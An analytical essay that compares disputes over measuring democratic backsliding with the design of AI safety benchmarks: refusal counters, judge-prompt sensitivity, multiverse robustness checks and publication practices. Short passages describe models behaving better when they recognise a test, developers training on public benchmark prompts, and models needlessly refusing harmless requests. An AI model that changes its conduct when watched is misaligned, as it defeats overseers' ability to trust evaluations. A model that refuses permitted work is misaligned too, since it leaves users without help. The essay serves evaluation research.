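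### Would subtle attacks show up in election results?

Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom lead V-Dem, reject the first premise. They argue that rulers who want to entrench themselves now mostly weaken courts, broadcasters and civic groups bit by bit, rather than stuffing ballot boxes or cancelling elections. This leaves in place the formal institutions that a fact-based index records. Publishing a test can also help cheats pass it. Some researchers look for election fraud in the second digits of reported vote counts, because officials who invent numbers tend to repeat certain digits. Once officials know this, they can randomise the digits.

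Little and Meng reasonably reply that incumbents usually weaken courts and broadcasters to win elections, so if subtle methods worked, incumbents would be losing less often. This reply fails only if something else was making them lose more often. Suppose voters in fair elections would have removed 30% of governments in 2000 but 40% today, because governments have become less popular. If control of the media now saves a quarter of the governments that would otherwise lose, 30% still lose, and the recorded rate does not change. Little and Meng raise this possibility and say they know of no evidence about it.

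Freedom House makes a different objection, that attacks on people's rights do harm even when the ruler later loses an election. Its scores for elections held fairly steady after the mid-2000s, while its scores for free expression, freedom of association and the rule of law fell. Counting only the most visible violations can also be misleading. In Russia, the Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 31 killings of journalists before 2010 and six afterwards. By that count press freedom improved, but independent Russian media now operate only from abroad.

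Someone who defines democracy by competitive elections, roughly as Little and Meng do, can accept Freedom House's figures and still say that democracy has held steady. For anyone who counts civil liberties as part of democracy, the first premise is much less plausible, and better election data won't change that.

### Are the records good enough?

To summarise the trend, Little and Meng averaged 12 indicators into an index. Knutsen and colleagues point out that it gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Turkey gets its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. China's score uses only four of the 12 indicators, all of them easy to satisfy, such as having a term limit in the constitution. Between 1980 and 2020, the index correlated at 0.56 with V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index among cases that V-Dem scored below 0.4, and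 at only 0.16 among the rest. (Each case is one country in one year.)

Little and Meng reply to critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that they never meant their index to score individual countries. That is a fair defence if the errors average out across the world. But Knutsen and colleagues also found that facts were more often missing for countries whose V-Dem scores were falling. These errors don't average out, because the declining countries drop out of the calculation. Little and Meng concede that their index is less informative where rulers have banned elections, but their trends are also flat among democracies alone, where missing data should matter less.

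Even simple facts take some judgement to record. Little and Meng took several indicators from NELDA, a dataset about elections. When two NELDA coders worked on the same cases, they agreed 83% of the time on average, and between 58% and 98% depending on the question. *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data* notes that even counting imprisoned journalists means deciding which sources to believe and how to define the concept. Little and Meng reply that V-Dem itself separates "factual" questions, which its staff and research assistants answer, from those it gives to experts. Both sides seem to be right, since all coding takes judgement, but deciding who won an election takes much less than deciding whether it was free and fair.

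### Predicting expert scores from facts

For *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues collected 26 observable indicators, mostly about elections, for 167 countries. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each country's expert-based score from these indicators. They used only data from before 2000, when experts had no reason to expect a worldwide decline in democracy. They then gave the model the indicators for later years and compared its predictions with the scores the indices published.

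| Average on a scale from 0 to 1 | 2001 | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem electoral index, published | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.494 |
| V-Dem electoral index, predicted | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House, published | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.526 |
| Freedom House, predicted | 0.563 | 0.633 | 0.641 |

The predictions for V-Dem's index peaked at 0.553 in 2017 and then fell to 0.542. Weitzel and colleagues count this as evidence of a slight decline, but they call the change minuscule and suggest that "stasis" might be a better headline than "backsliding". Little and Meng object to treating a change within the margin of error as evidence of decline.

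V-Dem's published fall is also small, averaging 0.037. Experts would produce an average drop of that size if they wrongly marked down 31 of the 167 countries by a fifth of the scale each.

The gap for Freedom House is much wider, and it opened soon after the organisation changed its procedures. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. A similar gap appears in the early 1990s, around the time Raymond Gastil left the project. He had scored every country alone for many years. Weitzel and colleagues can't say whether the later scores are better or worse. They conclude only that Freedom House's scores are probably not a reliable guide to change over time.

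Weitzel and colleagues' method assumes that the facts were related to democracy in the same way after 2000 as before. If rulers have since learned to silence critics without changing the election statistics, the predictions will be too high. They accept that this could explain the small gap for V-Dem but doubt that it explains the large one for Freedom House.

### Have the experts become gloomier?

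Knutsen and colleagues call the suspected error "bad-vibes bias" and looked for traces of it in V-Dem's data. From 2012 to 2022, the electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no clear change. Scores for free expression and censorship were among those that fell most often, while scores for matters such as vote buying fell least often. General gloom should have lowered scores more evenly, so this is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. But gloom could also concentrate on the countries and topics that get the most press coverage.

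V-Dem also lets experts revise their earlier scores. If experts had become stricter, some would presumably have lowered their scores for earlier years. Under 1.4% of experts revised their scores on any question between the 2019 and 2023 releases, and the revisions did not tend to be pessimistic. But experts whose standards have changed may not bother to revise their old scores.

Surveys suggest that V-Dem doesn't recruit unusually pessimistic people. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey, Helmke and Rau found that American political scientists whom V-Dem had invited rated 12 of 13 countries as more democratic than uninvited colleagues did. Political scientists also rated American democracy about 10 points out of 100 higher than the public did. *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators* (2023), which Little and Meng's reply cites as another check, found no sign that coding after particular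 events makes experts more pessimistic.

The most direct test is an experiment by Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who coded in 2024. Of these, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were more pessimistic about the world tended to be more pessimistic about the country they specialised in. The influence could run in either direction, because someone who studies a declining country may generalise from it. So the researchers asked about half the experts, chosen at random, about the world first. If thinking about global decline makes experts more pessimistic about their own country of expertise, this group should have rated that country's trend lower than the others did.

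They rated it 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey also asked about trends in restaurant quality, and those ratings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, which is harder to attribute to chance. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep a general mood from affecting their judgements about their own subject. They also found that experts' actual V-Dem scores followed their views of the country more closely than their views of the world.

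The experiment makes a large bias less likely but can't exclude a modest one. The estimated effects on democracy and restaurants are close enough that the true effects could be equal. One survey question also exposes people to far less pessimism than the ten years of headlines that both halves of the sample had already read.

### What could settle the dispute

Little and Meng reply that none of the tests in the 2024 exchange directly addresses a shift that all experts share. The 2025 experiment comes closer to addressing it but doesn't fully do so, so it is still unclear how much of V-Dem's small decline is real. It is also unclear why election results have stayed the same if rulers have become more repressive. Rulers may be failing to turn repression into votes, or voters may be punishing them for it.

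Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, thinks the dispute relies too heavily on the idea of facts untouched by judgement. On Crasnow's account, a measure is objective to the extent that it fits with theory, other findings and the purposes of research. For example, political scientists generally find that democracies don't go to war with each other, so a measure that implied they often did would need a convincing explanation. This check is sensible, but it is poor at detecting the bias that Little and Meng suspect, because if a whole profession had become gloomier, its theories, scores and findings might still fit together very well. Crasnow acknowledges that the account doesn't settle whether democracy has eroded.

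More facts about civil liberties would help. Democratic Erosion (2025), a project that catalogues events in which someone weakens or defends democracy, coded every Freedom House annual report from 2000 to 2023 and added 17,436 observations of erosion. Using the same source for every year makes the counts easier to compare, but if Freedom House's reports have become more thorough, the counts will rise even if the events haven't become more frequent.

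### Counting refusals

In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to an election record is a program that counts refusals by searching each reply for phrases such as "I can't". When a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, for example, the program counts the reply as a refusal if it contains such a phrase. The result is the same whoever runs the program.

| Reply | What the program records | What a careful reader would find |
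|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | No help with spying |
| "I can't condone this, but here is how people do it", with working instructions | Refusal | Practical help with spying |
| A cheerful guide whose steps don't work | Compliance | Willing, but no practical help |
| A warning that this may be illegal, and advice on raising the problem with the partner | Compliance | No help with spying, and useful advice |

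The program scores only the first reply correctly if the evaluation is meant to measure practical help with harm, but it also scores the third correctly if the aim is to measure willingness to help, as it was for HarmBench.

The program's bias can also change over time. Suppose a developer's models decline 90% of harmful requests every year, but the developer trains newer models to decline more tactfully, so the share of refusals that contain a stock phrase falls from 90% to 60%. The refusal rate the program measures then falls from 81% to 54%, even though neither the program nor the true refusal rate has changed.

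These numbers are invented, but fixed scoring rules have also caused problems in real tests. In the agent tests by Wang and colleagues, a small model looked weak at resisting planted instructions under one observer-invariant rule and fairly strong under another, because the two rules counted unusable outputs differently.

Evaluators can correct such errors more easily than political scientists can. They can have people read a sample of the replies the program graded and estimate how often it is wrong, as long as they repeat the check when new models come out. Political scientists can't give a second expert a complete record of what happened in a country that year.

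### When the meaning of "harmful" shifts

A harm rate can also rise because the standard has changed. Replacing an LLM judge can change the standard immediately, as happened with Sunkavalli's essay graders. If a benchmark is built on companies' usage policies, its categories may change when the companies rewrite those policies. Human graders may become stricter after reading about a scandal, but there is less evidence for this, and the tests on V-Dem's experts give reason not to assume it.

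News coverage can't make an LLM judge with fixed weights and instructions more pessimistic, but the judge's standard can still go out of date. For example, a judge trained to grade short chatbot replies may miss the harm in a long record of an agent moving files and sending emails.

Scores can become stricter without being biased. An explanation of how to imitate someone's voice becomes more dangerous once banks start identifying customers by voice, so graders would be right to mark the same reply more harshly. Political scientists have similarly become stricter about countries that let only men vote. Evaluators therefore need to find out whether the standard has changed and then decide whether the change is justified.

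### Behaving well on known tests

A ruler can look better in the records by shutting down a newspaper with a tax inspection instead of soldiers. Similarly, a developer can make a model look better on a public benchmark by training it on similar prompts, although this may also happen by accident if the benchmark ends up in the training data. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, without anyone having planned it.

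The evidence for models recognising tests is the stronger of the two. In peralice's experiments, mentioning a behaviour benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. If noticing a test has the same effect as being told about it, a model's measured cheating rate would fall from 34% to 20.5% when it went from recognising none of its tests to half of them, even if its behaviour towards users stayed the same. The experiments were tentative, but Anthropic's audits also linked awareness of a test to some of the model's choices.

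Evaluators have mostly shown only that they expect developers to train models towards known tests. MLCommons and the MASK team both keep prompts private, which allows a simple check. If a model does much better on the public examples than on private ones of the same difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones or on something very similar.

Little and Meng's challenge applies here too. If models were hiding bad behaviour during tests, it should show up when people use them, just as successful repression should show up in election results. Evaluators can look for it in samples of real conversations and in users' complaints. But no public record of chatbot harms is nearly as complete as the record of election results worldwide, so a lack of complaints would be fairly weak evidence that models behave well.

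### Separating a change in models from a change in standards

The most useful check is to have new graders score old replies. Suppose 10% of replies on a benchmark were graded harmful in 2024 and 14% in 2026. The evaluator has kept both years' replies and asks each year's graders to score both sets.

| Share of replies graded harmful | 2024 replies | 2026 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 graders | 10% | 9% |
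| 2026 graders | 16% | 14% |

By the published figures, models got worse by 4 points. But the 2026 graders flag 16% of the old replies, 6 points more than the 2024 graders did, so by the 2026 standard the models improved by 2 points. The 2024 graders also see a slight improvement. If the 2024 graders are no longer available, the other three figures still show that the standard became stricter. With all four, the evaluator can also check whether the change goes in the same direction by both standards. If it doesn't, the new graders may have a different idea of harm.

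Since 2020, V-Dem has similarly asked newly recruited experts who code recent years to score selected earlier dates as well, going back to 1900. This should reveal a general change in strictness, but it could miss a bias that affects only recent years. An expert might score 1990 fairly but be too pessimistic about last year because of recent headlines. AI evaluators can largely avoid this problem because stored replies don't change, and evaluators can mix old and new ones at random and hide the dates. Some graders will still recognise an older model by its style.

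Fixed vignettes are an easier way to check whether the standard has changed, and they would detect the stricter standards that Little and Meng suspect. But because a vignette supplies all the facts, it can't show whether people have become better at finding violations, so it would miss the effect of wider news coverage.

Wider news coverage can change a country's democracy score even if the country itself hasn't changed. Similarly, safety testers keep inventing better ways to provoke a model, and a new attack can raise the harm rate even if the model and the graders are the same as before. To measure this effect, evaluators have to try the new attack on the old model, which they can't do if the company has withdrawn it.

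## Testing whether a finding survives a change of definition

Evaluators can find out which conclusions depend on the standard of harm, even if they can't show that one standard is right. Suppose a buyer reads that model P is safer than model Q. If P does better whether "harm" means practical help with wrongdoing or offensive content, whether or not copyright violations count, and however the judge's instructions are worded, the buyer can choose P without settling any of those disputes.

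A claim is robust to definition if it holds under every choice of definition and scoring that a reasonable user might make. "P is safer than Q" can be robust even if P's harm rate varies widely across these choices, because Q's rate may vary with it.

A statistically significant difference between two models is one that chance alone would rarely produce, given one way of scoring them. A significance test therefore doesn't show whether the difference would survive another way of scoring. Replication means collecting new data, usually with the same scoring, so a bad scoring rule can produce the same wrong answer every time. Testing another thousand prompts would narrow the margin of error around a HarmBench score, but it wouldn't address the objection that HarmBench counts the wrong things.

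### From one analysis to 120

In a 2013 psychology study, Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported that single women were less religious at the fertile stage of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.012), and the same team found it again in a second study (p = 0.004).

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) re-examined the raw data. Durante's team had made several small decisions before running any test. For example, it counted women who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, but could just as well have counted them as being in a relationship or left them out. Steegen and colleagues also listed five ways to define the fertile days, two to estimate when the next period would start, three rules for excluding irregular cycles and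 two for excluding women who were unsure of their dates. Together, these choices give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent.

Steegen and colleagues ran the original test on the remaining 120 versions of the first study's data, and only 7 gave a significant result. That is about 6%, close to the 5% expected if there were no effect. They called this method multiverse analysis.

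People who build country indices had already developed something similar. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two checks. Uncertainty analysis measures how far scores and ranks move when the builder's choices vary. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each choice contributes to that movement. Citing Saisana and colleagues (2005), the handbook suggests repeating both while the index is being built.

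The procedure for an AI evaluation could go like this:

1. State the claim, such as "P is safer than Q".
2. List every choice behind the score, from the definition of harm to the treatment of unusable replies.
3. For each choice, list the options that someone could defend, with the reason for each.
4. Compute the result for every combination, leaving out any that contradict themselves.
5. Report the range of scores, the claims that never reverse, and the choices that overturn the others.

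The number of combinations grows quickly. Four definitions of harm, two policies on copyright, six treatments of unclear replies, four ways to combine two judges and 12 judge prompts give 4 × 2 × 6 × 4 × 12 = 2,304 scores for each model. Most of these scores take almost no extra work, because a computer can recalculate them from stored grades. Only a new definition or a new judge prompt requires more grading.

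Evaluators can't test every possible set of weights, so they sample them. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, ranks models under six profiles of user priorities and 10,000 random sets of weights. Models generally stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier depended on the weights. Buyers who disagree about the weights could therefore still use the same tiers.

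### Twelve prompts for the same judge

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied only one of these choices, the instructions to the judge. Zhang collected a response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade every response under each of 12 prompts. All the prompts defined a harmful response in the same way, as one that gives specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

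In six prompts, Zhang told the judge to split a response into separate claims and assess each one. In the other six, Zhang asked for a single overall assessment. Half the prompts in each group told the judge it was an experienced safety expert, and half gave it no role. Zhang wrote three versions of each of these four types. The table gives the percentage of responses the judge classified as harmful.

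| Judge prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, expert, 1 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Claims, expert, 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Claims, expert, 3 | 33.3 | 21.1 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Claims, no role, 1 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Claims, no role, 2 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
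| Claims, no role, 3 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Overall, expert, 1 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall, expert, 2 | 23.0 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Overall, expert, 3 | 37.4 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Overall, no role, 1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Overall, no role, 2 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Overall, no role, 3 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

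DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranges from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on how the evaluation prompt is worded, even though the responses and the definition of harm stay the same. Some of the differences in wording look trivial. The rate was 20.3% when the system prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and 37.5% when it began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content".

The table supports some claims much better than others:

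| Claim | Prompts under which it holds |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 is the least safe of the six | 12 of 12 |
| GLM-5 is less safe than Kimi K2.5 | 12 of 12 |
| GLM-5 is less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 12, with 2 reversals and 1 tie |
| DeepSeek V3's harm rate is below 20% | 3 of 12 |

Changing the judge's prompt affects the ranking of models less than it affects their rates. The average rank correlation between prompts (Kendall's tau) is 0.89, which means that two prompts typically disagree about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. But if a regulator set a limit of 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass or fail depending on how the judge's prompt was worded.

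A claim can hold under all the prompts and still depend on which requests are in the test. To check this, Zhang redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed between prompts in 83.6% of these samples, while DeepSeek V3's last place changed in at most 1%. Zhang also calls MiniMax M2's position as the safest model stable, but this claim is much weaker than the one about DeepSeek V3. Although MiniMax M2 doesn't rank behind another model under any prompt in the main results, its order relative to GPT-4.1 reversed in 51.5% of the samples.

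A simple sensitivity analysis of DeepSeek V3's column shows which choice matters most. For a balanced design like this one,

Share due to a choice = variance of the averages for its options / variance of all the scores.

The average is 22.7% for the claim-by-claim prompts and 29.8% for the overall ones, and this difference accounts for 18% of the variance. Giving the judge an expert role accounts for 1.5%. The choice among the three versions accounts for 73%, and the remaining 8% comes from combinations of choices. The choice of version therefore deserves more of an evaluator's time than the decision whether to split responses into claims.

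Copyright is the other big influence. Across the 12 prompts, the harm rate on copyright requests varied by 39.6 points. The next largest variation was 5.4 points, for misinformation, and the harassment rate didn't change. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it can move the overall rate by about 10 points on its own. A definition of harm that excludes copyright would therefore probably produce a different and much steadier score.

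Zhang had no human labels to compare with the verdicts, so the results don't show which prompt is most accurate. The judge was also one of the six models in the ranking. The average rank correlation fell to 0.74 in a further experiment with three judge models. However, each judge received only some of the prompts, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the judges.

The main limit here is that all 12 prompts use the same definition of safety. The finding that DeepSeek V3 is the least safe held when the wording changed, but it hasn't been tested with a definition that counts the harm of needless refusals, and it might not hold under one.

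### What to do with unclear replies

Judges can't always classify a reply as safe or harmful. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) studied this problem with 26 small language models, the kind that companies run on cheap local hardware. Harmful replies scored 0, safe replies scored 1, and anything in between scored 0.5. On HarmBench, the middle score was for replies that neither complied nor clearly refused. Small models often produced such replies, which were sometimes gibberish.

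The usual score is

Score = share of safe replies + c × share of ambiguous replies, with c = 0.5.

Counting gibberish as exactly half safe is arbitrary. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with c set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and again with the ambiguous replies left out. Two invented models can illustrate the effect of changing c. Model K gives 40% safe, 50% ambiguous and 10% harmful replies, and model L gives 60%, 10% and 30%.

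| Treatment of ambiguous replies | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful (c = 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Count as half safe (c = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Count as safe (c = 1) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Leave out | 0.80 | 0.67 |

L is better for a user who wants clear refusals, and K is better for a user who only wants to avoid harmful replies. But if one model has both more safe replies and fewer harmful ones than another, it ranks higher under all six treatments.

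In a subset of 16 models, GPT-4o judged 55% of the HarmBench replies ambiguous, and a model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places across the treatments. On SimpleSafetyTests, where only 6% were ambiguous, the average was less than one place. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the averages were 4.5 places on HarmBench and 1.2 on SimpleSafetyTests. On another benchmark, larger models gave far fewer ambiguous replies, so the choice of c probably matters much less for the leading models.

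Shaik and colleagues sensibly propose reporting the share of ambiguous replies. They also suggest an adjusted score, which multiplies the usual score by the share of replies that are not ambiguous. This would put L well ahead of K, at 0.59 to 0.33. But a model that wrote only gibberish would score zero, the same as a model that carried out every harmful request. The adjusted score is another option, though it is hard to defend if "harmless" means doing no damage.

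### When two judges disagree

An evaluator with two judges needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *KSAFE-MM*, tested 12 models that accept both images and text, using one set of prompts about Korean issues and another about general risks. They had GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B judge every response, then compared four rules. The table gives the average percentage of responses that counted as harmful under each rule.

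| A response is harmful if | Korean issues | General risks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano flags it | 21.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-235B flags it | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Either judge flags it | 30.9 | 37.9 |
| Both judges flag it | 13.8 | 19.2 |

Counting a response as harmful only if both judges flag it, rather than if either does, cuts the harm rate by about half and can also change what "harm" means. One model wrote a comment mocking delivery workers who were protesting about safety. GPT-5 nano passed it because it contained no actionable instructions, while Qwen3-235B flagged it for belittling the workers. The "either" rule can therefore count an insult as harm even if it helps nobody commit a crime, while the "both" rule excludes this one.

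The most and least vulnerable models are the same under all four rules. Gemma 3 27B was the most vulnerable on Korean issues and A.X-4.0-VL-Light on general risks, while HyperCLOVA X THINK and GPT-5 nano were the least vulnerable. But the choice of rule does affect the order of the models. On general risks, the rankings from the "either" and "both" rules have a Kendall correlation of 0.52, so about a quarter of all pairs of models swap places. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the rule affects only the level of the scores.

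The four rules agree about the safest models, but none of them deducts anything for refusing harmless requests. On Korean issues, HyperCLOVA X THINK refused 51.0% of requests and GPT-5 nano 41.9%, more than any other model, and Kim and colleagues found that both also tend to refuse harmless requests on a separate test. Under a definition that counts harm from refusals, the two models could rank much lower. The OECD handbook likewise notes that a robust country index isn't necessarily a sensible one, because every version of it can share a flaw in the underlying concept.

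### Honesty scores depend on the format

Tests related to honesty have the same weakness. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice form and as open questions. One set of questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models avoided sycophancy 19.6 percentage points more often when they answered in their own words. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while an LLM judge graded the open ones, so the gap includes any difference between the two grading methods. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because a report could present the score from either format as "the sycophancy score".

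Gringras also tried replacing the LLM judge with a program that looks for stock refusal phrases. Using it on the same responses would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### What outsiders need

An evaluator can run these checks alone, but critics have little reason to trust a list of options that the evaluator chose. Critics can run their own tests only as far as the evaluator's published material allows.

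| Published material | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|
| The average for each category | Weights, and which categories count |
| Every grade from every judge | Pass marks, treatment of unclear replies, rule for combining judges |
| The models' responses | The judge and the definition of harm |
| The definition, judge prompts and exact model versions | One part of the judge's instructions at a time |
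| The code | Treatment of missing or unusable outputs |

V-Dem comes close to this standard for democracy. It publishes its question wordings, each expert's ratings, and three versions of every expert-based indicator: one on a continuous scale, one on the scale the experts used, and one giving the single most likely answer. Users who distrust the statistical model can use the ratings to build their own.

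Publishing the grades also helps people find mistakes. Zhang's main results give GLM-5 a swing of 18.6 points across the prompts, but an appendix meant to repeat the calculation gives 6.4. The appendix figures seem to come from the three-judge experiment, since they nearly match its largest and average swings. Anyone with the individual verdicts could settle this in a few minutes.

AI evaluators have reasons for secrecy that V-Dem doesn't have. Developers might train on public prompts, and a file of successful responses to requests about chemical weapons would itself be dangerous.

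These reasons apply mainly to the text of the prompts and responses. An evaluator could withhold the text and still release a table with each item's number and hazard category, the model's name and every judge's grade. Other researchers could use the table to change the weights, drop the copyright category or recount the unclear replies, but they couldn't apply a new definition of harm without reading the responses.

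Evaluators can restrict access to the text itself. Kim and colleagues release their dataset only to verified researchers, for research use. An independent body could also run new definitions on the secret material and publish the results. The JRC does something like this for country indices when their developers ask. One such audit (JRC, 2017) examined an index of governments' commitment to reducing inequality, testing the ranks against changes in the weights, the formula and the handling of missing data. The JRC found the ranks robust for only about a third of the countries, though it judged the index as a whole reliable.

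Under both arrangements, someone still controls access. A company that can choose its auditor, or decide who counts as a verified researcher, can keep out its harshest critics. Publishing everything for the less dangerous categories would reduce that problem. Releasing a model's rude jokes, for example, carries little risk, and evaluators can write new prompts when developers have trained on the old ones.

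### Who decides which options are reasonable?

A finding is robust to definition if it holds across reasonable definitions, but people can dispute which definitions are reasonable, just as they dispute what "harmless" means. An evaluator can make almost any claim look robust by leaving out rival definitions, and a critic can make every claim look fragile by adding enough strange ones.

Zhang's results show how easily the first of these could happen. With the claim-by-claim prompts, GLM-5 was less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 all six times. A researcher who had used only those prompts could have honestly called the finding robust. With the overall prompts, GLM-5 was less safe three times, Sonnet was less safe twice, and they tied once.

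Short and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that researchers can often defend their choices on methodological grounds but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. Since nearly all options are defensible, defensibility alone is too weak a test for including one. Where possible, Steegen and colleagues used options that Durante and her collaborators had chosen in other papers, which made the options hard for that team to dismiss as unreasonable. AI evaluators could do the same by scoring a developer's model under the definitions in the developer's earlier reports and in its competitors' reports.

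*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) recommends collecting the options from many people. This stops one team from controlling the list, but a crowd of machine-learning researchers may share blind spots that nurses or songwriters wouldn't have, so people affected by the score should also be able to nominate definitions.

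People can still disagree about what belongs on the list, but anyone who rejects a finding has to name the option that overturns it and defend that option in public. A critic might show, for example, that a ranking reverses if copyright doesn't count, which is much more useful than calling the benchmark biased.

Averaging over several wordings of a prompt is a sensible way to reduce noise, because nobody has a principled reason to prefer "assess" to "determine". But people disagree on principle about definitions, and an average over them would not measure what anyone means by the concept. Evaluators should report results separately for each definition. They should not call a claim "75% robust" when it holds in 9 of 12 versions, since that percentage depends on how many versions of each kind someone happened to write.

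### Does a wide range invite selective quotation?

If an evaluator publishes a range of 13.3% to 37.5%, the developer can advertise the low figure and a rival can advertise the high one. A single official score would at least stop people from picking the figure that suits them.

But someone still chose the judge prompt behind a single score, possibly after seeing the results from other prompts, and readers can't tell whether that happened. When the full table is public, a journalist can look up the developer's 13.3% and see that it is the lowest of 12 results.

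Evaluators can make misuse harder by choosing one version as the headline before they see any results. Gringras registered the main plan in advance, including an analysis of 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways to handle unreadable answers. A broader exploratory analysis covered 384 combinations. Registration doesn't prevent mistakes, and Gringras had to register replacement questions after realising that the ones chosen to test sycophancy tested factual recall. But because the first plan was on file, readers can see what changed and why.

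Evaluators can also lead with comparisons instead of rates. A developer could truthfully quote 13.3% for DeepSeek V3, which would sound fairly good by itself but worse next to the other five models' rates of 0.5% to 8.3% under the same prompt.
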